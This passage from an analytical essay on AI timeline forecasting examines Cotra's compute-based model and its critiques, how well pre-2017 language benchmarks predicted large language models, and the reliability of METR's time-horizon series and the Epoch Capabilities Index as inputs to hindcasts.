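| Hobbhahn, 2022, best guess | Lower requirement, faster algorithms, new weights | 2036 |
| Tournament forecasters, 2022 | Slower growth in spending and in computing per dollar | About 2090 |

All four use the same equations, but their dates span sixty years. Other forecasts based on the brain's computation also vary. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000, two decades before Cotra's report, that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. If it does, their dates will look excellent, although Cotra had a more detailed model and more data.

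Two different corrections can also give the same date. The shortened model gives 2030 if we keep Cotra's growth rates and lower the requirement from 10^35 to about 10^29 FLOP, or if we keep 10^35 and use the faster growth. We therefore can't tell from a 2030 date alone whether Cotra overestimated the requirement or underestimated growth.

The record to 2025 is weak evidence against accepting both corrections in full. With a requirement of 10^29 and the faster growth, a developer could have afforded transformative AI by 2025, but there is no agreement that anyone has built it. The evidence is weak because Hobbhahn thinks it could take up to four years to engineer, train and deploy such a model after the compute becomes affordable.

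Hobbhahn's broader criticism is that the model treats the price of computing and the rate of algorithmic progress as single fixed values, so its output looks more certain than it should. In the shortened model, the date is 2050 if algorithms halve the requirement every three years, 2039 if they halve it every 16 months, and 2033 if they halve it every eight months. Hernandez and Brown had already published the 16-month rate when Cotra wrote. A forecaster who spread some probability over all three rates would have given the 2030s a much larger share, and would have needed to know nothing from after 2020 except that a rate as fast as eight months was possible.

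In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030, where she had previously given that chance for 2036. Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar for what a model must be able to do. She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but she now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough, because that would speed up the rest. She also thought AI systems might get there after training on short tasks. Both changes lower the compute requirement, and Alexander treats her requirement as roughly right in his review. So in two years she had moved her median halfway to 2030, largely for a reason other than the one he later blamed.

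A reader of that update asked what her model would have forecast with only the information from 2018, and whether it would have predicted 2020. Such a hindcast might have shown how quickly the compute requirement changed as new results came in.

### Whether compute was the right thing to track

Alexander also defends the model's structure on grounds other than the corrected date. He argues that AI has improved since 2020 because developers built larger data centres, that researchers can measure better algorithms as a multiple of compute, and that nobody has needed a new paradigm. He counts only two breaks in the trends: the faster growth in training runs from around 2010, which Cotra already knew about, and the jump in time horizons around 2024. He concedes that the model may have come close by luck.

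A reply on LessWrong disputes the 2024 break. According to the reply, GPT-5 used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier GPT generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models reason for longer when they answer, which Cotra's model doesn't include. The reply presents this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. One commenter thought it mattered less, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, whereas training costs are paid once and spread over every use.

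The reply also objects to combining rough guesses. If an estimate multiplies five quantities, and each guess is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is off by a factor of about five. The reply's own example, a guess at the number of car dealerships in the United States, missed by about a factor of ten. The error can be arbitrarily large if one of the guesses has no connection to the truth. The reply argues that Cotra's anchors have no such connection, and it singles out the evolution anchor because nematodes account for most of its computation. Alexander answers that the high and low anchors cancel, and that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The evolution anchor is then harmless, but the forecast depends entirely on one anchor that nobody has been able to check.

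Wrong inputs are harder to tell from a wrong model in AI than in climate science. Climate scientists estimate forcing mostly from the gases and particles in the atmosphere, and they measure warming separately, with thermometers. Researchers infer algorithmic progress from how well AI performs, so this input depends on the output. If AI improves faster than its training compute explains, an analyst can attribute the difference to better algorithms, and the model with corrected inputs will fit. The analyst could also count gains from longer reasoning as algorithmic progress. To guard against this, an analyst could measure algorithmic progress on one set of tasks and use it to predict scores on others before looking at those scores.

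## Whether language benchmarks before 2017 pointed to large language models

At the end of 2016, a forecaster could have started from AI systems' scores on language tests, as well as from compute and brain size. Large language models came to dominate the field within a few years, so those scores may have been an early sign.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or character in a text. Researchers scored these models by how well they predicted text they hadn't trained on, usually with a measure called perplexity. To forecast today's systems from perplexity, a forecaster would have had to extend its trend to a future date and then predict what a model with that perplexity could do, such as answer questions, translate or write code.

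### Perplexity and bits per character

Suppose a model reads a four-word sentence and gives the words that actually occur probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. A word with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits, so these words cost 1, 2, 3 and 6 bits, an average of 3. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average, which here is 8. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among eight equally likely words. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, use an equivalent formula for N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

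perplexity = e^(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Bits per character is bits per word divided by the average number of characters per word, counting the space. English words average 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so 3 bits per word is about 0.55 bits per character.

The choice of unit changes how large an improvement looks. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) describes one gain as both a 35% cut in perplexity and a 10% cut in bits.

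### The record at the end of 2016

The One Billion Word benchmark, which Chelba and colleagues at Google released in December 2013, has about 0.8 billion words, roughly a thousand times as many as the older standard test, the Penn Treebank. Jozefowicz and colleagues preferred the larger benchmark because models tend to memorise the Penn Treebank's training text, and many ideas that help on small datasets fail on large ones.

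The table gives the best One Billion Word scores, using the earlier results that Jozefowicz and colleagues list beside their own.

| Year | Best single model | Best combination of models | Bits per word (combination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 51.3 | 43.8 | 5.45 |
| 2015 | 51.3 | 41.0 | 5.36 |
| 2016 | 30.0 | 23.7 | 4.57 |

In September 2016, *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) still gave 30.0 as the best result for a single model.

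On the Penn Treebank, a neural network combined with older methods reached a perplexity of 92.0 in 2012 (lower is better). A single large network reached 78.4 in 2014. In November 2016, Neural Architecture Search produced a network that scored 62.4. It used the most compute of the systems tabulated earlier.

Other tests measured tasks directly. Researchers score translation with BLEU, which rates the overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. On a standard English-to-French test, neural systems rose from about 35 in 2014 to about 41 in 2016. SQuAD, a reading test from June 2016, consists of questions about Wikipedia passages. A simple baseline scored 51% and people scored 87%. By the end of the year, the best systems scored near 80%. Progress was much slower on Winograd schemas, where a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to in a sentence that takes common sense to interpret.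 The best entry in a July 2016 contest got 58% right, not far above guessing.

The translation and SQuAD systems were trained on many examples of their own task, so someone extrapolating their scores would have predicted better specialised software for each task.

A forecaster in 2016 would have had to collect these scores from papers, because nobody had put them together. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wrote in June 2017 that there was no good single place to find the best results in machine learning. It then launched one, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, by Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser.

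### Extending the perplexity trend

The projections below are illustrative calculations, not published hindcasts. They extend the single-model record on the One Billion Word benchmark to January 2019, when Transformer-XL, a model from Carnegie Mellon and Google, scored 21.8.

In January 2016 the record had stood at 51.3 for two years, so a forecaster extending the trend would have predicted about 51 for 2019. Jozefowicz and colleagues published their result the next month. By December 2016 a forecaster would have seen the record fall from 51.3 to 30.0 in 26 months, or 0.36 bits per word a year, which gives about 15 for January 2019. The January forecast is more than twice the true score, and the December forecast is about a third too low. As with training compute, the result depends heavily on whether the forecast is made before or after one paper.

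Extrapolating the 2012 to 2016 trend on the Penn Treebank gives a perplexity (lower is better) of about 44 for May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 scored 20.5. Earlier models were trained on the Penn Treebank's own small training set, while GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of words from elsewhere. The trend missed this change, which no earlier score on the test could have revealed.

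A forecaster could have done better by looking at how scores varied with model size. Jozefowicz and colleagues tried networks with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 memory units, with the rest of the design unchanged, and got perplexities of 54.1, 48.2 and 43.7. Each doubling reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per word. They discussed this under the heading "Size Matters" and reported that their best models were the largest that fit in a graphics card's memory. The best results took three weeks on 32 cards, or 672 chip-days, which puts the run between Deep Speech 2 and Xception in the earlier table.

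Anyone who combined this with the growth in training compute, which was clear by 2016, had good reason to expect perplexity to keep falling. They would still have been guessing at the rate, because three sizes of one kind of network cover only a fourfold range, and the later records came from the transformer, a 2017 design.

### Linking perplexity to abilities

One argument for the link was already old. Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which he last updated in 2009, argues that a perfect model of human text could pass Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. For any question q and answer a, the model can calculate

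P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

where P(q) is the probability that the question occurs in human text and P(qa) is the probability that the question occurs followed by that answer. If the question has probability 10⁻²⁰ and the question followed by "Paris" has probability 6×10⁻²¹, the model should answer "Paris" 60% of the time. People would do the same, because the probabilities describe what people write.

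This argument is valid for a perfect model, but it doesn't establish which questions a model with a perplexity of 30 can answer, or whether a model with a perplexity of 20 can answer many more. Perplexity averages over all words, so most of an improvement could come from predicting grammar and common phrases better, while the words that carry an answer stay as hard to predict as before. Mahoney also called it an open question whether a program could learn a language model from unlabelled text alone.

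Published evidence for a practical link concerned language models used as parts of other systems. A speech recogniser has to choose between phrases that sound nearly the same, such as "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach", and a language model rates the first as more likely. Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that better language models "often (although not always)" improve speech recognition and translation. The character-level paper also reports word error rates in speech recognition alongside perplexities. In both speech recognition and translation, however, developers had built the rest of the system for the task, and the language model helped to choose among the system's candidates.

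Jozefowicz and colleagues mention in passing that models trained on film subtitles could give basic answers to questions about the colours of objects or facts about people. This was the closest result to an ability that models had not been trained for. Subtitles contain many questions and answers, so the models had examples to learn from even though nobody had labelled them. But the result was a demonstration, with no measurement of how the answers improved as perplexity fell.

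None of these works relates perplexity to how well a model answers questions, translates or writes code without training for the task, so a forecaster would have had to devise that relation. The One Billion Word benchmark was also poorly suited to this, because its builders shuffled the sentences. Being able to follow an argument across a paragraph or remember an instruction doesn't improve a model's score on it, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in both abilities.

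The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave separate dates for when AI would be able to write essays and Python code, and perplexity scores were no reason to expect a single system to do both.

### Human prediction as a finish line

Even without a link at each level of perplexity, a forecaster could have used one fixed point, the level at which a model predicts text as well as a person. Shannon estimated this level in 1951 in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He showed a subject part of a passage from a book, had the subject guess the next letter until the guess was right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. After seeing the preceding letters of a long passage, the subject guessed 80 of 100 letters on the first try.

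The counts give limits on the entropy of English, the average information in each character. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy lies between these two sums:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

An identical copy of the subject could rebuild the text from the guess counts, so the counts hold all the information in the text. This gives the upper limit. For passages of about 100 letters, the lower and upper limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

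That range is much too wide for a forecast. At 5.5 characters per word, 1.3 bits per character is a perplexity of about 140, and 0.6 is a perplexity of about 10. Models in 2013 had already easily beaten the 1.3-bit figure. One that relied on counts of short phrases had a perplexity of 67.6, or about 1.1 bits per character, though it was nowhere near human intelligence. The conversion is rough because the benchmark counts punctuation marks as words.

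At the hard end, the December 2016 trend reaches a perplexity of 10 around August 2020, three months after GPT-3 came out. This near match is a coincidence rather than a successful prediction of large language models, since the best published models on the benchmark were still far from 10 then, and the date depends on using Shannon's lowest figure.

Better human data wouldn't have settled the question. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, report that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They cite estimates from other experiments of about 1.6 bits per character for several people, and between 1.29 and 1.90 for twelve people who bet on the next letter in a 1978 study. They repeated Shannon's experiment online with 683 people and estimated 1.22, while the best computer model by then had reached 1.08 on other text.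 If that comparison is fair, computers were better than people at predicting text by 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

People used estimates of how well humans predict English text to forecast AI, and their forecasts were too early. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney cited a 1996 model that had reached 1.22 bits per character, but said it was unclear whether the problem had been solved, because the human figure was in doubt. His *Ph.D. Dissertation Status* page said that a plot of compression results suggested AI was "close to being solved", and that a solution would need 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ characters of training text.

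In 2006 the Hutter Prize began paying for better compression of text from Wikipedia, which requires the same skill as predicting it. The record before the prize was 1.466 bits per character, according to the organisers' page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. When an entrant reached 1.319 in 2007, Baldrson's Slashdot post *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* announced that compression was within 1% of the threshold for AI, which was Shannon's figure of 1.3.

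### What forecasters had by the end of 2017, and in 2020

Evidence for the falling trend became much stronger a year after the vantage date. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained models at the Chinese company Baidu on ever larger shares of the same data, in four fields, using about 50 years of graphics-card time. Once there was enough data to learn from, the error ε fell along a power law in the amount of data m:

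ε(m) = α × m^β

A better design lowered α but left β, the steepness of the curve, almost unchanged. The last column of the next table is calculated from the values of β, assuming the power law continues.

| Task | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 10 times as much |
| Translation | −0.128 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 1,600 times as much |
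| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | About 40,000 times as much |

The errors are in different units, so the rows are only loosely comparable. Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly. Readers could have taken this as a sign that language was the least promising of the four fields. They could also have been optimistic, because tenfold more data cuts the error in word prediction by 14%, which would lower a model's error from 5 bits per word to 4.3 and its perplexity from 32 to 20.

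A developer could also use these curves to estimate how much compute a given accuracy would need, as long as the power law held. Hestness and colleagues expected it to end eventually at an irreducible error, which remains because the text itself is unpredictable, but none of their real tasks had reached that point. They measured prediction errors and did not test whether a model with a lower error could do anything new.

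To extrapolate benchmark scores to larger models, forecasters needed results from one model family, trained at several sizes and tested on many tasks. In 2019 OpenAI tested GPT-2 on tasks it had not been trained for, and the 2020 GPT-3 paper reported scores for eight model sizes. Lukas Finnveden used these scores in his 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to project how larger models would do on several benchmarks. He stressed that the benchmarks differed from the training task of predicting the next token, so the known scaling laws for prediction did not directly give benchmark scores. He had to estimate a separate curve relating prediction to benchmark performance, using data that did not exist in 2016.

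To make the tests comparable, Finnveden rescaled each score so that random guessing was at one end and his estimate of the maximum possible score was at the other. He later added newer models to the same graphs. The first follow-up, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, added PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and a second in 2023 added PaLM-2 and GPT-4. In both follow-ups, he compared the new results with a forecast he had already recorded.

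Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) covered a wider range of models, with 36 sizes from 11 designs across five orders of magnitude in compute. Overall performance rose fairly smoothly with scale, consistent with an S-shaped curve. Such a curve is hard to extend from its bottom end, because scores barely above guessing give little indication of when the steep part will begin. In 2016 language models had no scores on most such tests, so a forecaster would not have had even low scores to work from.

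### How much of the signal was there

The best case that benchmarks pointed to large language models begins well before 2016. Mahoney's 1999 paper, *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed replacing Turing's test with a numerical measure of how well a program compresses text. Mahoney and the Hutter Prize therefore singled out text prediction as the thing to watch long before it succeeded. According to Hestness and colleagues, a 2001 study that used up to a billion words had already found what looked like a power law when a program learned to choose between easily confused words. By the end of 2016, a forecaster also knew that larger networks predicted text better and that developers were buying much more compute. The character-level paper stated that bigger networks should improve perplexity further. Together, these findings support the forecast that someone would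 build a very large text predictor and that it would answer questions.

This account explains the timing and the scale badly. The same argument had seemed to put AI within reach in the 1990s and again in 2007, and it contained nothing that would have made 2016 different. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, roughly 300 times as much text as Mahoney's upper figure of 10¹⁰ characters. Mahoney foresaw the direction best, but he advised against a benchmark larger than a gigabyte, which would have steered developers away from the method that worked. He did so partly because he thought that more text would encourage programs that simply counted phrases and would make worse language models.

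The strongest argument that singling out perplexity relies on hindsight is that in 2016 it was one of many measures of language ability, and a minor one outside language modeling. Translation and SQuAD scores were rising quickly, and they suggested a future of separate systems, each trained for one job. Researchers mostly valued perplexity as a quick way to check a component. Someone who picks it out now does so because GPT-3 was trained to predict text, which is the ability perplexity measures. Yudkowsky complained about this kind of choice, where the trend is selected after the outcome is known. Even a forecaster who had chosen perplexity in 2016 would have had no measured link between it and performance on any task.

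But a few people had already bet on text prediction, with a stated reason and a public scoreboard, so the case for it doesn't rest on hindsight alone. Their reason turned out to matter, since the formula for P(a | q) describes how a model trained only to predict text can produce an answer. A fair hindcast from 2016 could include their view as a minority position. How much weight to give it would be a matter of judgement, and anyone making that judgement today knows that GPT-3 worked.

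## Measuring old models on new tests

The language tests of 2016 gave forecasters only several short records. Analysts can now build a longer record through retrospective measurement, which means running old models on tests written after those models came out. The main example is METR's time-horizon series, which *AI 2027* extrapolated.

A single benchmark seldom covers many years, because it can rank only models that pass some of its tasks and fail others. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested models released between 2019 and 2025 on several sets of software tasks. The table gives the models' average success rates on two of the sets.

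| Model | Year | Tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds | Tasks that take people 1 minute to 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 40% | Not run, counted as 0% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 2023 | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 98% | 30% |
| o1 | 2024 | 100% | 54% |
| o3 | 2025 | Not run | 65% |

The models of 2019 to 2022 all score about zero on the longer tasks, and every later model scores about 100% on the short tasks, so comparing models across all six years requires both sets.

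### Computing a 50% time horizon

To put such different tasks on one scale, Kwa and colleagues rated each by how long it takes a person.

1. Time people on each task. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software, machine learning and security and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts. If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task's length is one hour.
2. Let each AI model attempt each task about eight times, and count every attempt as a pass or a fail. Where a task gives a graded score, the pass mark is a human level of performance.
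3. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. If t is the length of the task and h and β are numbers fitted for that model, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

4. Read off h. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. Plot the logarithm of h against release dates for all the models and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the doubling time.

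The parameter β sets how fast a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would pass 82% of ten-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

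A one-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new results, GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

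### From nine models to six years

Kwa and colleagues began with nine models from 2023 and 2024, used only the longer tasks, and found that the time horizon doubled about every six months. But only two of the models were from 2023, and with the 2024 models alone the horizon doubled about every three months. Over five years, the slower rate gives a thousandfold increase and the faster one a millionfold increase, so the data were of little use for a forecast.

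They therefore wrote a set of single-step tasks to extend the record into the past, such as choosing which of four files most likely contains a password. The shortest took people less than two seconds. The task writers did not run any model on the tasks first. Of 71 tasks, they dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

The new tasks made it possible to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. GPT-2's time horizon was 2 seconds, and o3's was 110 minutes. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). Without the short tasks, the doubling time for models released since 2023 is 172 days, a difference that Kwa and colleagues consider within the margin of error.

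They treated this as a check on the trend. It is like a hindcast in reverse, because a line fitted to recent models predicts the horizons of older ones that nobody had yet measured. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023. A rough calculation back to February 2019, at 172 days per doubling, gives 0.8 seconds for GPT-2, against the measured 2 seconds. The error is little more than one doubling in four years, but the recent trend was so uncertain that many other results would also have agreed with it.

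### The revisions of 2026

METR has since changed the series several times. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), in January it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and moved to different testing software. It remeasured 14 of its 33 models, none of them from before 2023.

The next table shows the doubling time in days under each version. The last row comes from a chart the writer Dror Poleg made from METR's results file, with data up to April 2026.

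| Version | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 207 | 172 | Not comparable |
| Old tasks, models to late 2025 | 196 | 165 | 109 |
| New tasks, January 2026 | 196 | 131 | 89 |
| Poleg's chart | 188 | 129 | Not given |

The long trend looks stable, but METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its earliest points could not change. The recent trend became about 20% faster because the estimates for GPT-4 fell and those for the newest models rose.

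The results for a single model show how much a trend depends on the version of the tests. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old tasks and 3.6 minutes on the new ones. As an illustration, the table below extends a line from this model through GPT-5, released in August 2025, to a horizon of one month of work (167 hours).

| Values used | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Doubling time | One-month horizon |
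|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8.5 min | 138 min | 159 days | April 2028 |
| Old, except for GPT-4 | 3.6 min | 138 min | 122 days | August 2027 |
| New | 3.6 min | 214 min | 109 days | April 2027 |

Revising GPT-4 alone brings the date forward by almost eight months, and revising both models brings it forward by a year. METR fits its line to more models, so each one affects the line less. Most of the new estimates also fall inside the old intervals, but the one for the November 2023 GPT-4 is just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

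In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting software, which had included a penalty that pulled β towards zero. The penalty made every curve too shallow and raised the 50% horizon for the strongest models. akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded METR's first published 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, as 14.5 hours. After the correction it was just under 12 hours, although nobody had rerun the model.

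METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) covers other defensible choices. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7 hours. Surprisingly, editing the data so that Opus 4.6 passes every task shorter than 15 minutes lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer. This matters most for models near the upper end of the suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the curve.

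By then the suite was running out of hard tasks, as ordinary benchmarks do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged version as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next revision in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about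 a working week, and that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

Both news articles also state that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper reported seven. A hindcast from 2025 should use the paper's growth rate.

### What can go wrong

The people who build a retrospective test know which models they want to measure. Kwa and colleagues used mostly text-based tasks because current AI is better at text than at images. Their shortest tasks were answering multiple-choice questions and filling in a missing word, which suit a program that predicts text. A test of AI progress designed in 2019 might well have included games, images or robots, and the same models would then have shown a different trend or none.

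A computer also had to be able to score every task. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that this favours clear-cut work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, with slower growth during 2026. Kwa and colleagues had partly tested this objection by rating tasks for "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but on tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. So up to 2025, the clean tasks seem to have exaggerated how capable models were more than how fast they improved. However, none of the tasks was very messy, so this is weak evidence about projects such as writing a research paper.

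Old models may also benefit from methods developed after their release. Kwa and colleagues ran most models in a program that lets them alternate written reasoning with commands, an approach that researchers published after GPT-3. For the short tasks, they first gave models worked examples. Someone testing GPT-2 in 2019 might have used neither method and got a lower score.

The bias can also run the other way, because researchers put more effort into testing new models. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time on each of o1 and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and very little on the others. Even changing the testing software can shift the results. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes in METR's old software to 6.0 in the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164.

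Some of the human times are estimates. In the 2025 paper, researchers estimated the length of 21 of the 169 tasks because they had no successful human attempts. In the enlarged suite, they estimated 26 of the 31 longest. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because researchers overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to between 7 and 8, but METR warns against relying on that figure.

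How long a task takes also depends on who does it. On a few real software problems from METR's own work, hired professionals took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon in hours therefore refers to the time a skilled newcomer would need.

OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues tested the closest models still available, which OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and plotted them at the original release dates. If the substitutes are better than the originals, the early part of the trend line is too high and growth looks too slow. GPT-2 could not read enough text at once to use the testing program, so Kwa and colleagues gave it zero on all the longer tasks without running them. They think this is reasonable because the substitute for GPT-3, a far better model, also scored zero, and removing the zeros barely changed the results.

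The remaining problem is combining the short tasks with the longer ones. METR staff did the short tasks, and their timer covered only reading the question and answering it. Contractors did the longer ones, and on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes they spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The times for short and longer tasks therefore measure somewhat different things. There are also few tasks between about 15 seconds and 4 minutes, and success rates change abruptly across that gap. GPT-3.5 passed 95% of the short tasks and 1% of the longer ones, so the task length at which it would succeed half the time probably lies in the gap, and the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

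Errors in the horizons of the oldest models have a limited effect on the estimated doubling time because the record is long. A line from GPT-2 to o3 gives a doubling every 193 days, taking GPT-2's horizon as two seconds. If its true horizon were a quarter of that, half a second, the doubling time would be 165 days. If it were four times as long, eight seconds, the doubling time would be 233 days.

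### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI maintains another long series, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. Like the model of Ho and colleagues, it assigns each AI system a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. Analysts can use scores that developers and others have already published, so they don't have to time people or run old models again.

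The method links old and new models through tests that some of them share. Suppose model A scores 20% and model B 80% on an easy test, while B scores 20% and C 80% on a hard one. With the simplest S-shaped curve, B is 2.8 units above A and C is 2.8 above B. C is therefore 5.5 units above A after rounding, though A and C never took the same test. If B had scored 90% on the easy test, C's lead over A would grow to 6.4 units, even with the same results for C.

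Vintage matters differently here because a new release can shift the ratings of models from years earlier. Kwa and colleagues point out that methods of this kind estimate each task's difficulty from all the models' scores, so one model's rating can depend on how others performed. In METR's method, a model's horizon depends only on its own results and the human times, and it changes only when METR alters the tasks, the runs or the fitting.

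The data linking systems across benchmarks can also be sparse. Ho and colleagues had scores for only about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. Developers choose which scores to publish and have an obvious reason to prefer flattering ones. An index unit also has no everyday meaning, whereas a time horizon is at least a length of human work.

The choice of models affects the index too. In November 2026 METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on access to unreleased models and internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on the ECI had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. thezvi adds that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace, but that the unreleased models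 rule this out. Forecasters outside Anthropic did not have those data in October 2026, and readers still lack some of them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Whether such a series can feed a hindcast

A retrospective series can test the structure of a timeline model. The *AI 2027* forecasters, for instance, had to choose between exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, and a record of horizons going back to 2019 bears on that choice. The test is valid even if nobody knew those horizons at the time.

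The conclusion still depends on the version of the data. The next table shows another illustrative calculation, which extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale through GPT-2 and the first GPT-4 to April 2025, when OpenAI released o3.

| Version of the data | GPT-4, March 2023 | Forecast for o3 | Measured for o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 5.4 min | 73 min | 94 min |
| New tasks | 3.5 min | 38 min | 121 min |

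With the old values, a forecast of steady exponential growth is off by 22%. With the new ones, the forecast is too low by a factor of three, and an analyst would conclude that growth had sped up after 2023. The new tasks are probably better, since METR removed some with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. But GPT-2's value comes from the old suite in both rows, so the second row mixes two versions of the suite, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

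The series cannot show what a forecaster in 2019 would have concluded. GPT-2 existed then, but the tasks, the human completion times and the idea of the measure did not. Kwa and colleagues credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with proposing in 2023 to measure AI by the length of human work it can match, and they note that Cotra had used a related idea in 2020. Even a forecaster who had thought of the measure in 2019 would have had only one data point, too few to estimate a trend. An analyst who starts a model in 2019 with "a horizon of 2 seconds, doubling every seven months" is using a result from 2025.

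METR published the series in March 2025, and people began making forecasts from it. Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon around mid-2029 if the long trend continued. Using the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they put half the probability in 2027, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven models. If GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about 40 hours at its release in September 2026, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in about April 2027. On present evidence the faster trend was the better guide, though the 40-hour figure comes from press reports and a different set of tasks.

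Two forecasts from early 2026 differed widely despite using the same time-horizon series. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, revisits a forecast that started from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. From there, the growth rate since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, METR published an estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. *METR time horizons now 10x year* presented the growth rate since 2024 as the important finding in the January revision, but predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

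A hindcast from the end of January 2026 could use only what METR had published by then, which included three growth rates. Extending Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes to September 2026 gives about 15 hours at the rate since 2019, 24 hours at the rate since 2023, and 48 hours at the rate since 2024. Reporting only the 48-hour figure because it is closest to a working week would be data snooping.

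## How much a successful or failed hindcast shows

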